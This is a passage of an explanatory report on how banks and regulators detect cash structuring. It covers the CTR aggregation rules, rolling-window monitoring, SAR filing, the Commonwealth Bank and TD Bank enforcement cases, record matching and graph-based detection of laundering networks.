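In 2024 GAO concluded that the aggregation requirements needed to be simpler and clearer. Its staff had interviewed representatives of 13 banks and other depository institutions, as well as industry groups and regulators. Many of the institutions' representatives said a key challenge was adding up transactions by conductor, the person who physically makes the transaction.

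When a stranger pays $4,000 into a shop's account at ten in the morning, the teller cannot know whether he will pay $7,000 into another account at three. If he does, the bank must report who he was. It can ask everyone for identification in case they return, or ask nobody and try to identify him afterwards. FinCEN acknowledged in its 1992 ruling that a bank may have to do the latter. The bank must then make a reasonable effort to identify him, such as searching its records or telephoning the shop, and report whatever it finds.

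The banks GAO interviewed had very different policies. Some recorded the person conducting every cash transaction, and others started at low amounts. One large bank started at $500 because it thought the aggregation rule required this, and said it often collected information it never needed. Three other large banks recorded nobody below $10,000. Large banks with plenty of lawyers had read the rule in opposite ways, which shows that it is unclear, though a sample of 13 is too small to show how common each policy is.

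FinCEN lets a bank leave out the details of the people who made the transactions and tick a box for "aggregated transactions" instead. GAO lists three conditions: every transaction was below the threshold, at least one took place at a teller's window, and the bank did not identify any of the people who made them. The last condition is a little perverse, because it makes the box easier to use for banks that ask fewer customers for identification. A bank that asks for it at $500, for example, will usually be unable to use the box.

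Adding together all the transactions that one person conducts can also produce reports that are hard to use. A courier who deposits cash for several unrelated shops may exceed $10,000 even if no single shop does, and the CTR will then name all of them. One large bank told GAO it had come across CTRs with more than 750 parties, which it split up by region. Officials at two federal agencies said such large reports can combine unrelated transactions and make the money hard to trace.

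Representatives of two banks suggested that Treasury drop the conductor from the rule and add up transactions only by beneficiary, who is usually a customer the bank has already identified. This would make compliance much easier, but one person could then deposit $9,000 into each of five friends' accounts on the same afternoon without triggering a CTR, even if the same teller served him every time. Banks would depend on somebody finding the deposits suspicious. GAO observed that Treasury had made few changes to the aggregation rules after it began requiring SARs on structuring, so there may be some duplication to remove, but the risk of missing deposits like these is a good reason to keep some of it.

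Congress ordered Treasury to review the CTR requirements by January 2022, including how banks should aggregate businesses with a common owner. FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendation and said again in June 2025 that it was working on the matter, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The American Bankers Association, which lobbies for banks, has also asked FinCEN to "reform complex aggregation requirements".

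A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports without making the rule clearer. *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (Loudermilk, 2026), an amendment to the House bill *H. R. 1799* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would raise each $10,000 threshold in the CTR regulations to $30,000 and update it every five years. A committee sent the bill to the full House with an amendment in March 2026. With a $30,000 threshold, the woman could deposit her $27,000 at once without a report. Someone with $81,000 could still deposit $27,000 on each of three days, and the bank would still have to decide whose identification to take.

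### Other windows

Other rules use longer windows or looser tests. The most useful comparison is Form 8300, which shops, car dealers and other businesses outside the financial sector use to report cash payments of more than $10,000. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business must add together all of a payer's transactions within 24 hours. It must also add together transactions over a longer period if it knows, or has reason to know, that each is part of a connected series.

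The regulation gives the example of a coin dealer who sells the same person $9,000 worth of gold coins on each of three successive days. If the dealer has reason to know that the sales are connected, he must report $27,000. The woman in the earlier examples can deposit her cash over three days without the bank filing a CTR, but a dealer who sold her coins on the same schedule might well have to report the sales.

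When a buyer pays in instalments, the business adds up the payments for a year. Suppose a buyer pays $11,000 in January, $4,000 in February, $6,000 in March and $12,000 in May, all for the same purchase. The seller reports the first payment because it exceeds $10,000. The next two total exactly $10,000, which does not exceed the threshold, but the May payment brings the total to $22,000, so the seller must file a second report.

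Form 8300 also covers some payments that a bank would not count as cash. If a customer buys $13,200 of gold coins with $6,200 in banknotes and a $7,000 cashier's check, the dealer must report the sale. The rule is narrower than the one for banks when a customer pays at several branches of a business. Each branch counts separately unless it, or a central office, would ordinarily have reason to know who was paying at the others. A racetrack may therefore not have to report someone who bets $3,000 at each of five windows.

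A shop can add payments together over a longer period than a bank can because a sale links them. The regulation defines a transaction as the event that causes the buyer to hand over cash, such as the purchase of a car, and the seller knows which payments belong to it. Bank deposits have no equivalent event, and often only the customer's intention to split a larger sum makes three of them a series.

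The other regimes mostly add together transactions made within about a day. A US bank adds together a customer's cash purchases of money orders or cashier's checks on one business day if an employee knows about them, and must keep identifying records once the total reaches $3,000. Canada's regulations on the proceeds of crime require a report when cash receipts reach C$10,000 within 24 consecutive hours.

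The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which will apply from July 2027, uses a more open test. It requires a firm to carry out checks on an occasional customer, rather than file a report, when linked transactions reach a set value. It defines linked transactions as those with a similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant features in common, over a specific period. The regulation does not fix that period, and the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority must draft technical standards that set the criteria for recognising a link.

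| Rule | Amount | Window | What links the transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, banks | More than $10,000 in cash, in or out | One business day | Same person made them or benefits, and the bank knows |
| CTR, casinos | More than $10,000 in cash, in or out | One gaming day | Same test; slot machine jackpots do not count |
| Money orders and bank checks bought with cash | $3,000 to $10,000 | One business day | Same buyer, and an employee knows |
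| Form 8300 | More than $10,000, including some checks | 24 hours, with no fixed limit for a connected series; one year for instalments | Same payer; after 24 hours, the business must know or have reason to know of the connection |
| Canada | C$10,000 or more in cash | 24 hours | Same person made them or benefits, and the business knows |
| EU regulation of 2024 | €10,000 or more; €3,000 for cash | Not fixed in the regulation | Similar origin, destination and purpose, or other shared features |

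### Why Treasury left a gap

The definition of structuring covers transactions "on one or more days", but a bank only has to add together cash transactions from the same business day. Banks noticed the difference as soon as Treasury proposed the definition in 1988. Some feared they would have to track every customer's cash from one day to the next.

A Treasury notice told banks there was "no need to set up separate tracking systems" for cash that exceeded $10,000 only over several days, because a bank had to file a currency transaction report (CTR) only if the total exceeded $10,000 on one business day. If staff or a computer system gave a bank reason to suspect structuring, the notice said, the bank should check its records for any CTR it had failed to file and report its suspicion to the criminal investigators at the local IRS office. Banks later reported such suspicions in suspicious activity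 reports (SARs) instead.

This was a legal explanation, and it did not address whether one day was the right length. The better defence of a short window is that a longer one would also catch ordinary shops. Under the present rule, someone who wants to avoid reports can deposit $10,000 every business day, or about $2.5 million a year, without triggering a CTR. If the bank added up cash over a rolling window of five business days, he could deposit no more than $2,000 a day on average, or about $500,000 a year. But any shop that banked more than $2,000 a day would exceed the limit in every window. With a window of 20 business days, the figure would fall to $500 a day for both the depositor and the shop.

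A patient launderer and an honest shop can therefore deposit the same maximum amount unreported. Lengthening the period over which deposits are added together lowers that maximum for both, but does not help the bank distinguish between them. Treasury could exempt more shops, but launderers would then have more reason to use an exempt shop.

The law gives banks a narrow rule that a computer can apply every evening, and it makes customers liable for a broader offence that covers transactions spread over any period. A customer who learns exactly when the bank's business day ends can time her transactions to avoid the CTR, but doing so is a crime.

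Treasury's notice gives the example of a customer who asks a bank employee about the reporting rules. The employee explains them, including the ban on structuring, and the customer then decides to deposit only $9,000. The employee has done nothing wrong, since explaining the law is different from advising someone how to evade it, and the bank doesn't have to file a currency transaction report. But if the circumstances lead the bank to believe that the customer is avoiding a report, it should tell the authorities. If it sees repeated deposits just under $10,000 and refuses to look into them, Treasury may treat it as having known about the structuring.

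## How do banks spot splitting that the daily total misses?

Banks add up each customer's cash over several days or weeks, and staff look into totals that seem unusual. No US regulation sets the period or amount they must use. In 1989 Treasury said banks did not need separate systems to track cash across days, but that was before they had to file suspicious activity reports. FinCEN wrote in a 2005 letter on structuring that a bank must have systems for identifying suspicious transactions, and that its program should detect deposits split across different business days. How closely a bank monitors its accounts should depend on its products, locations and customers.

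Some cases begin when a teller notices something odd. A small bank may also have an employee read lists of cash transactions, while a large one relies mostly on software. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the part of the examiners' manual that covers SARs, suggests filtering for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and for smaller ones, of perhaps $3,000 each, that add up to a large total, such as $30,000 in 15 days. The manual also warns against a filter that responds only when a day's cash exceeds $10,000, which merely repeats the CTR calculation and so misses the most common kinds of structuring.

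### A rolling-window rule

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop deposits $6,000 in cash on Wednesday, $7,500 on Thursday, $8,200 the following Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. He has deposited $30,700 in five business days, but no day's total exceeds $10,000, so his bank files no CTR.

The bank also has a rule with a rolling window, which moves forward each business day. Let d(t) be the cash a customer deposits on business day t, and let k be the number of days in the window. The rolling total is:

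S(t) = d(t) + d(t − 1) + … + d(t − k + 1)

If S(t) exceeds a chosen amount T and every deposit in the window is $10,000 or less, the software raises an alert so that a person will examine the pattern.

Let k be 5 and T be $20,000. The owner's total is $6,000 on Wednesday, rises to $13,500 on Thursday and stays there on Friday. On Monday it reaches $21,700, and the software raises an alert. The total peaks at $30,700 on Tuesday. The next Wednesday, the first deposit drops out of the window, leaving $24,700, and on Thursday the total falls to $17,200. The three days of alerts all concern the same four deposits, so it makes sense for the bank to review them as one case.

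A fixed window that reset every Monday would give totals of $13,500 for the first week and $17,200 for the second. Neither exceeds $20,000, so neither would trigger an alert. A customer who knew about the reset could deposit $10,000 on each of Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday, or $40,000 in four business days, without triggering an alert or a CTR. With the rolling window, he could deposit only $20,000 in any five business days without an alert.

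The condition that every deposit be $10,000 or less creates a loophole. If the owner had also deposited $10,001 on the Friday, the bank would have filed a CTR for that deposit, but the rule would not have raised an alert about the other four. The bank can close the loophole by summing only the deposits of $10,000 or less.

A rule about cash also misses people who buy money orders elsewhere and deposit them. The FFIEC notes that these money orders often have consecutive numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp, so a bank that examines them may still spot the splitting.

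### Choosing the window and the amount

The table shows when the furniture shop owner's deposits would first cause an alert under different settings.

| Window, in business days | His highest total | T = $10,000 | T = $20,000 | T = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| 2 | $17,200 | Thursday | No alert | No alert |
| 3 | $17,200 | Thursday | No alert | No alert |
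| 4 | $24,700 | Thursday | Monday | No alert |
| 5 | $30,700 | Thursday | Monday | Tuesday |

A longer window or a lower T catches him under more settings, but it also catches more ordinary shops, just as a longer window for CTRs would. A shop that deposits the same amount every business day triggers alerts if that amount exceeds T divided by k. With a five-day window and a T of $20,000, the limit is $4,000 a day. Doubling the window or halving T lowers it to $2,000. If 40 of the bank's shops each deposit $3,000 a day, either change will produce alerts about all 40 every business day, while the furniture shop owner is still only one case.

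Banks can avoid some of these alerts by using different settings for different customers. For a grocer, the software might compare each week's cash with her usual takings, or with those of similar shops. But a customer's history can be a poor guide to what is normal for that type of business. FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business, which would normally withdraw cash to pay its customers. If one had always deposited large amounts of cash instead, its latest deposits would match its history but still be suspicious.

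### Testing the settings

The FFIEC expects a bank to test its monitoring settings periodically, but does not prescribe a particular test. It also expects the bank to be able to explain why the settings suit its risks, to have someone independent check that the system works, and to have the compliance officer or senior management approve most changes.

A common method is to sample cases just above and just below the alert line. With T at $20,000, analysts might review 100 alerts with totals between $20,000 and $22,000, and 100 customers who caused no alert because their totals were between $18,000 and $20,000. Ideally, the analysts would not know which group a case came from. If they would have reported many of the customers below the line, T is too high. If they find almost nothing to report just above it, the bank can consider raising T.

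The samples have to be fairly large. Even if analysts find nothing suspicious in 100 cases below the line, up to about 3% of all such cases could still be suspicious, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the bank has 10,000 cases below the line, it could be missing about 300 suspicious ones. A clean sample of 300 would reduce the upper limit to about 1%.

This method can show that T is slightly wrong, but it doesn't help detect splitting that stays far below the threshold. Someone who deposits $3,000 a week for a year never comes near $20,000 in five days. It also can't reveal that the software is missing some transactions altogether.

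### What the analyst checks

The alert about the furniture shop owner shows only that he deposited a lot of cash in amounts small enough to avoid a CTR. An analyst then has to work out whether he meant to avoid one.

She will probably start with the account's history. If the shop has deposited about $6,000 or $7,000 in cash on most business days for years, the alert is easy to explain. If it usually takes cards and deposits $500 in cash a week, the larger deposits are a change from its usual pattern. FFIEC's *Appendix F*, a list of warning signs for money laundering, includes sudden changes in a business's cash pattern, cash deposits that look very different from those of similar shops nearby, and repeated deposits at a cash machine that stay below a threshold. The list comes with a caution that a warning sign is not by itself evidence of a crime.

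The analyst should also consider innocent reasons for splitting cash. The IRS manual on structuring, written for examiners of businesses such as check cashers and money transmitters, gives insurance as an example. A shop's policy may cover only a certain amount of cash on the premises, so the owner goes to the bank before he exceeds it. If the limit is $10,000, his deposits will all be just below the CTR threshold. But on a busy day he might have to go twice, and the bank would then file a CTR on the combined amount, whereas someone trying to avoid reports would wait until the next day to make the second deposit.

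Fees can also explain a split. In the manual's example, a customer needs to wire $12,000, which normally costs $100. For two weeks the company charges $20 for each transfer below $4,500, so he sends three transfers of $4,000 and saves $40.

An analyst often learns most by finding out how much cash the customer had at the time. The manual tells examiners to compare a business's deposits with its daily cash records, and to check whether the cash it holds back rises and falls in a way that keeps each deposit at or below $10,000. A bank does not normally have its customers' cash records, but it can ask about them. Suppose the furniture shop owner had a clearance sale, and his receipts for each day match his deposits. He never had more than $10,000 to deposit at once, so he had no large sum to split. But if he sold a delivery van on Wednesday for $30,700 in cash, he could have deposited all the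 money that day, and the analyst would want to know why he did not.

Banks may be reluctant to ask customers about their transactions because it is illegal to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report (SAR). In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued a joint statement on this. According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the statement confirms that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists. The IRS manual suggests asking about the transactions first and the reporting rules last, since people who think they are under suspicion become defensive and explain less.

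The same checks apply to the FFIEC's example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and again on Wednesday. With a five-day window and a threshold T of $15,000, these deposits would trigger an alert because they total $19,800. But the bank should not assume that the customer is structuring, and two deposits are very little evidence of a pattern.

### When the bank must file a SAR

The furniture shop owner's deposits are well above the $5,000 minimum for a SAR, so the bank must file one if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that he split the cash to evade a report. It does not have to prove that he committed a crime. The bank knows if he tells a teller that he is keeping his deposits small to avoid the form, and it suspects if the analyst concludes from the van sale that he was probably doing so. It can also have reason to suspect when its staff overlooked facts that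 should have made them suspicious, so carelessness does not excuse a failure to file.

FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed in October 2025 that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a suspicious activity report. A footnote in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) adds that banks may still use suitably tailored automated monitoring. So a bank can keep its filter for cash between $7,000 and $10,000, but it does not have to file a report based on an alert alone.

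The legal test was not new, but there was good reason to restate it because banks are tempted to file SARs in any doubtful case. Federal law protects them from civil liability for filing, even about transactions below the $5,000 minimum, while a bank that fails to file a required SAR can face a large penalty. In the announcement by FinCEN (2025), Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley said SARs should give law enforcement useful information without "overwhelming the system with noise". The guidance helps banks that were filing merely because a deposit was close to $10,000, but it helps less with slightly suspicious cases, which an analyst still has to judge.

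The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. FFIEC says this period starts when somebody reviews the activity and finds that it meets the definition of suspicious, not when the software raises an alert. The deadline therefore does not limit how long an alert can wait for review. FFIEC asks only that banks complete the review within a "reasonable period of time".

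If the bank decides not to file, it does not have to record why. FFIEC's manual tells banks to document these decisions, but the 2025 answers explain that FinCEN had encouraged this, not required it. They add that a short note is usually enough if a bank chooses to write one. Banks would be wise to keep writing the notes, because to improve their settings they need to know which alerts did not lead to a filing, and why.

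Regulators did not change the duty to file SARs on structuring in 2026. In April they proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs, but K2 Integrity, a consultancy, noted that the proposal did not extend to revising SAR and CTR requirements. FinCEN renewed an order requiring some businesses near the southwest border, such as money transmitters, to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 2027. Customers there who want to avoid a report have to stay below $1,000, so a monitoring rule built around $10,000 would target the wrong amounts.

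### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. Between 2012 and 2015, Commonwealth Bank of Australia failed to report 53,506 large cash deposits on time because a computer program did not search for one transaction code. The details are in the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), which includes a statement of facts that the bank agreed with AUSTRAC, the Australian counterpart of FinCEN.

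In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them to an account immediately. Its reporting program found these deposits by searching for two transaction codes. In November the bank started using a third code for some of them, to remove an error message in its online banking, but nobody added the new code to the search. The mistake lasted almost three years. The bank discovered it only after AUSTRAC read a suspicion report that mentioned two large cash deposits and it could not find the corresponding cash reports.

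Another data error affected the monitoring of 778,370 accounts. When the bank merged data from two systems in October 2012, it left blank the field that showed whether each of these accounts was personal or commercial. The monitoring rules depended on that field, so they did not always produce alerts as intended. The bank found the error in June 2014 but did not finish filling in the blanks until October 2015.

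No choice of window or threshold would have prevented either error, because both were in the data. Commonwealth Bank's staff were also sometimes slow to review alerts, in one case by 18 months. On 40 occasions they failed to report suspicious activity on time, and in 22 of these the bank never reported it. Staff had reported a similar pattern on the same account within the previous three months and thought that was enough. US rules are more lenient on timing. FinCEN's 2025 answers let a bank report continuing activity in 90-day periods, so it can file the second SAR up to 150 days after first detecting the activity.

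Senior management was at fault too. The machines accepted cash anonymously and without a daily limit, and monthly deposits grew from less than A$1 million in May 2012 to about A$1.7 billion in May 2017. In July 2016 the bank judged the remaining risk to be low, reasoning that it was identifying suspicious transactions because it was filing suspicion reports about the machines. But those reports could not show which ones it had missed. The bank began to introduce daily limits in November 2017, three months after AUSTRAC sued.

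In June 2018 the bank agreed to pay A$700 million, subject to court approval. According to Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case*, A$125 million of this was for the late cash reports and A$100 million for the accounts the bank had not monitored properly.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, deliberately left most of its transactions unmonitored. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to three conspiracies, which the Department of Justice lists as failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program, failing to file accurate CTRs, and laundering money. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that from January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored transactions included most checks and all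 domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles payments such as wages and bills.

TD Bank's monitoring rules were also out of date. The IRS says the bank added no new ones from at least 2014 until late 2022. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) puts the start of that gap a little later, since it mentions a dozen new rules between 2013 and 2015. The order says that the bank used some of the vendor's standard rules when it set up its software in 2008, without considering whether they suited its business. The bank stopped changing its rules during a software upgrade that began in late 2016 and finished two years behind schedule, then stopped again while it replaced the system. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

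Even when the software worked, the bank had too few people to review its alerts. According to FinCEN, the backlog exceeded 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the next year, the global head of anti-money-laundering responded in part by looking for ways to make reviews less thorough. In 2020 an internal report listed a supposed clothing company that was moving $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, when the pandemic had reduced many businesses' cash takings. An analyst had drawn particular attention to the company, but the compliance officer's only comment was to ask for the report every quarter instead of every month.

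TD Bank's rules, data and staffing all failed, mainly because the bank would not pay for them. Executives expected spending to stay level from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". The attorney general said, in remarks transcribed in Rev's *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against Td Bank*, that three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and that five employees were involved in at least one of the schemes. The bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US authorities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering*.

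The program rules that regulators proposed in 2026 would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. TD Bank's conduct would clearly qualify as systemic. Commonwealth Bank's missing code is harder to classify, because it was an isolated technical mistake that delayed 53,506 reports. Under such a standard, regulators would need to judge a mistake by its effects rather than by how small it looks in the software. In October 2026, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described the overhaul as still a proposal, with debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

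### What machine learning adds

A rolling-window rule uses only the amounts and dates of a customer's deposits, but a machine-learning model can consider many other facts. For the furniture shop owner, these might include how much cash he deposited last year, how much similar shops deposit, and whether he has ever made a deposit of more than $10,000. The bank can train such a model on past cases, so that it gives high scores to customers who resemble those whom analysts reported. The bank can also use a model that needs no past cases and picks out accounts that differ from their peers.

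This could help with the 40 shops in the earlier example. A fixed rule flags every shop that deposits enough cash, while a model can give a low score to a shop whose cash deposits are steady and typical of its trade. The model might also flag someone who keeps changing the size and timing of his deposits but never exceeds any of the bank's limits.

FinCEN's April proposal encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI, and says that innovation can help show that a program is effective (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss says banks could get credit for using AI effectively, and that the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN makes it final. Regulators' support for machine learning is not evidence that models catch more structuring than fixed rules do.

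The main objection to using a model is that its alerts are harder to explain. The bank can explain the alert about the furniture shop owner simply by saying that he deposited more than $20,000 in five business days, with no deposit over $10,000. A model may give him a score of 0.87 after combining hundreds of variables. Software can list the variables that raised the score most, such as a sudden increase in cash, but the list only approximates how the model calculated the score.

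This matters less for a single SAR. The analyst has to describe what the customer did and why it is suspicious, and she can do that from the deposits and the van sale without mentioning the score. It matters more when examiners ask the bank to justify its whole system. FFIEC expects management to be able to explain its filtering criteria and to control changes to them, but a model that keeps adjusting to new data may change its criteria without anyone's approval.

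A model trained on past decisions also learns to predict what analysts would report, including their mistakes, because banks seldom find out whether the customers they reported were really structuring. If analysts used to file a SAR on almost any deposit near $10,000, the model will give those deposits high scores, even though the 2025 guidance says the amount alone is not enough. The model also learns nothing from transactions that the bank left out of its data, and TD Bank left out most of them.

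A cautious bank could keep its rolling-window rule and use a model only to decide which alerts analysts should review first. Every alert would then have a simple explanation, and analysts would probably reach the most suspicious cases sooner. But the bank would still miss any splitting that stayed within the rule's limits, which is where a model might have helped most.

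## How are different people's transactions linked?

A bank links different people's transactions by looking for something they share, such as an address, a telephone number, a company they both own or an account where their money ends up. None of these proves that the people are working together, and any test loose enough to catch those who are will also link some strangers.

Adding up each customer's cash misses structuring when several people deposit for one principal, the person whose money it is. Suppose the woman with $27,000 gives $2,700 to each of ten friends, who deposit it in their own accounts on Monday. None of them comes near $10,000, or the $20,000 that triggered an alert about the furniture shop owner. A longer window would not help, because even over a whole year each friend would have deposited only $2,700 of her money.

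Using helpers also creates problems for the person structuring. The IRS manual lists fees, the time that small transactions take and the need to involve other people as disadvantages of structuring. Professional launderers have to recruit strangers, and *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) reports that they lure young or financially vulnerable people with promises of quick cash. Every recruit could keep the money or talk to the police, and also leaves records at a bank.

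### What the helpers have in common

The best evidence of who owns the cash is a helper's own statement. If a friend tells the teller that the $2,700 belongs to the woman, the bank knows to add it to her total. But tellers seldom ask about a deposit that small, and a friend who has agreed to hide the owner will probably lie.

The next best evidence is where the money goes. If the ten friends pay cash straight into the woman's account, the bank doesn't need to link them, because her daily total already includes the cash. If they use their own accounts and transfer the money to her on Wednesday, her daily cash total won't include it, but the bank can still trace the transfers to her. If they hand the money back in banknotes, the bank has no transfers to trace.

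Addresses and telephone numbers are easy to compare, but a match is easy to misread. Two customers at one address may be a married couple, students in the same house or tenants who have never met. A shared telephone number is usually stronger evidence, although phone companies reissue old numbers. A bank may know from its account-opening checks that companies share an owner, but as with CTRs, common ownership alone doesn't show that they are acting as one.

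Timing and amounts can also connect people. Ten deposits of exactly $2,700 at one branch within an hour would be unlikely to happen by chance, unlike ten deposits of different amounts over two weeks. *Tide* (2026), which presents a program for generating artificial laundering data, found that bursts, delays and regular intervals were enough for software to detect laundering, even without seeing which accounts had paid which. However, the program had put those timings in the data, and a real launderer can tell her friends to make their deposits on different days.

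A bank can link different people's transactions more reliably by combining clues that have separate causes. Marriage explains why a couple has a shared address, a shared telephone number and a joint account, so these are not three separate pieces of evidence against them.

### Record matching

A bank has to know which records describe the same person before it can compare its customers. The defendant in *Tobon-Builes* bought his cashier's checks under several names, and an honest customer may appear twice because a clerk misspelled her surname. Record matching scores how likely two records are to belong to one person.

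Many programs use a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, such as date of birth, the bank estimates m, the probability that the field agrees if two records belong to the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees if they belong to different people. The program multiplies the odds of a match by m/u when the field agrees and by (1 − m)/(1 − u) when it disagrees.

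Suppose a bank has 10,000 records, and 500 people appear in them twice. The records form 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, of which 500 are true matches, so the odds that a randomly chosen pair is a match are about 1 to 100,000. The table shows one pair as an example, with invented but plausible probabilities.

| What the program compares | m | u | Multiplies the odds by | Odds of a match | Probability |
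|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Date of birth agrees | 0.98 | 1 in 20,000 | 19,600 | 1 to 5 | 16% |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 186 to 1 | 99.5% |
| First name differs | 0.90 | 1 in 200 | 0.1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |

A shared date of birth multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by almost 20,000, but the program compares so many pairs that most of those with the same date of birth still belong to different people. The matching surname is enough to link the records. The different first name lowers the odds only a little, since the clerk might have entered a nickname.

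The method is weak because it usually treats the fields as independent. Twins share a surname and a date of birth, so the program would give a 95% probability that they were one person, despite their different first names. A sensible bank links only the highest-scoring pairs automatically and has someone check those with middling scores.

Record matching would also fail to link the woman's ten friends, because they are ten different people and a program that works properly will keep their records separate. The bank could use the same arithmetic to score how likely two customers are to be working together, but it would need to know how often accomplices share an address or telephone number. Few banks have enough confirmed cases to estimate that well.

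### False links and chains of strangers

Even a test that wrongly links only one pair of strangers in 100,000 can produce mostly false links. A bank with 10,000 customers has 49,995,000 possible pairs, so the test would produce about 500 false links, involving up to 1,000 customers. If the bank had 50 pairs of real accomplices and the test found all of them, only 50 of its roughly 550 links, or about 9%, would be correct.

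False links are a bigger problem for larger banks, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of customers. The same test produces about 2,000 false links at a bank with 20,000 customers and about 5 million at a bank with a million customers, where each customer has an average of ten.

Banks can reduce the number of false links by comparing fewer pairs of customers. If the 10,000 customers are spread evenly across 100 postal districts and the bank compares only people in the same district, it has 495,000 pairs to test and should expect about five false links. But it would miss any helper who lives in a different district. The error rate may also rise, since neighbours have more in common than strangers do.

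Errors get worse when the bank joins links into groups. Suppose Anna and Ben share a street address because they live in the same apartment block, Ben has a telephone number that used to belong to Carla, and Carla pays rent to the same landlord as David. If the software groups everyone connected by any chain of links, Anna and David end up in the same group with no direct link between them. If each of the four deposits $4,000 on Monday, the group's total is $16,000. If each link had an 80% chance of reflecting a real association, and the links were independent, the chance that all three did would be about 51%.

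With enough customers, such chains can join nearly all of them into one group. If false links fall at random and the test still errs once in 100,000 pairs, each of 10,000 customers has an average of 0.1 false links, and most false groups are just pairs. At 100,000 customers the average reaches one. Above that, one giant group is expected to form, by a standard result in the mathematics of random networks. At 200,000 customers it would contain about 80% of them. The exact figure would differ in practice because false links cluster around families and apartment blocks. But a linking rule that worked well in a trial at one branch could still be useless for the whole bank.

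The simplest protection is not to follow chains of links. A bank could require every member of a group to have a direct link, supported by two kinds of evidence, to the suspected principal or to the account that received the money. Anna and David would then not be grouped together. The bank would also fail to group a launderer with any helpers she reached only through an intermediary, which is a real loss but probably worth accepting. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, warn people who build these systems against guilt by association.

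### Following the money through a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. Banks and researchers treat each account as a node and each transfer as an edge from the sender to the recipient. When the ten friends send $2,700 each to the woman's account, the graph has ten edges meeting at one node, which is the fan-in pattern.

Ordinary rules tend to miss fan-in, where many people send money to one account. Deprez and colleagues note that business rules often check the payments between each pair of accounts separately, so ten transfers from ten friends would each look unremarkable. A fan-in rule would instead check all the transfers into an account, and might raise an alert when it receives at least eight transfers below $3,000 from different people within a week.

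That rule would also flag a landlord with ten tenants, or the treasurer of a tennis club. An analyst can tell these cases apart by looking at the payers' own accounts. Tenants mostly pay out of their wages every month. The friends each deposited cash, sent the woman the same amount two days later, and may never have paid her before.

Deprez and colleagues built a score that takes in this wider neighbourhood. They looked for a pattern called scatter-gather, in which one account sends money to several intermediaries, who pass it on to one destination. In the simplest version, with a single account at the far end, the score is:

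score = f − s

Here f is the share of the intermediaries that deal with the far account, and s is the share of all possible pairs of intermediaries that deal with each other. Suppose an account deals with four others. If all four deal with the same far account and never with each other, the score is 1, a perfect match for the pattern. If only three of them deal with the far account, f falls to 0.75. If two of the four also pay each other, that is one pair out of six, so s is 0.17 and the score falls to 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58. Friends and relatives often pay each other, while hired helpers generally have no reason to. The lowest possible score in the full version is −1.

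The team planted laundering schemes in 66 artificial networks. On average, 53% of the ten highest-scoring accounts in a network belonged to a scheme. When the researchers fed the scores of each account and its neighbours into a decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no rules, the share rose to 98%. The test was easier than it sounds, because in the smallest networks between 40% and 74% of all accounts were part of a scheme. The method did much worse when the helpers were existing customers with ordinary payments of their own, as the woman's friends would be. Only 3% of the ten highest-scoring accounts then belonged to such a scheme. The decision tree raised this to 34%.

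The researchers also used a simulated banking world from IBM with 515,080 accounts. For about 0.4% of these accounts, laundering made up more than a tenth of transactions. Among the 1,000 accounts with the highest scores, only 16 were launderers. The best decision tree found 175. A graph neural network, a model that learns from an account's connections, found 717 when it could also use the amounts and numbers of payments. The shape of the network was therefore a fairly weak clue on its own. As is usual with such models, an analyst cannot easily explain the neural network's results.

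Graph methods also have to divide a large network into pieces before processing it. Deprez and colleagues split theirs into communities of accounts that mostly deal with each other, and ignored payments between communities. On the IBM data, this removed only 4% of the transactions in scatter-gather schemes but 55% of those in fan-in schemes. A bank that used the same settings to look for fan-in would discard over half the evidence before beginning its search.

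Tariq and colleagues also divide the network into fixed communities, but they add a separate group built around every account. Both steps rely on a weight for each edge:

weight = amount ÷ everything the sender sent + amount ÷ everything the recipient received

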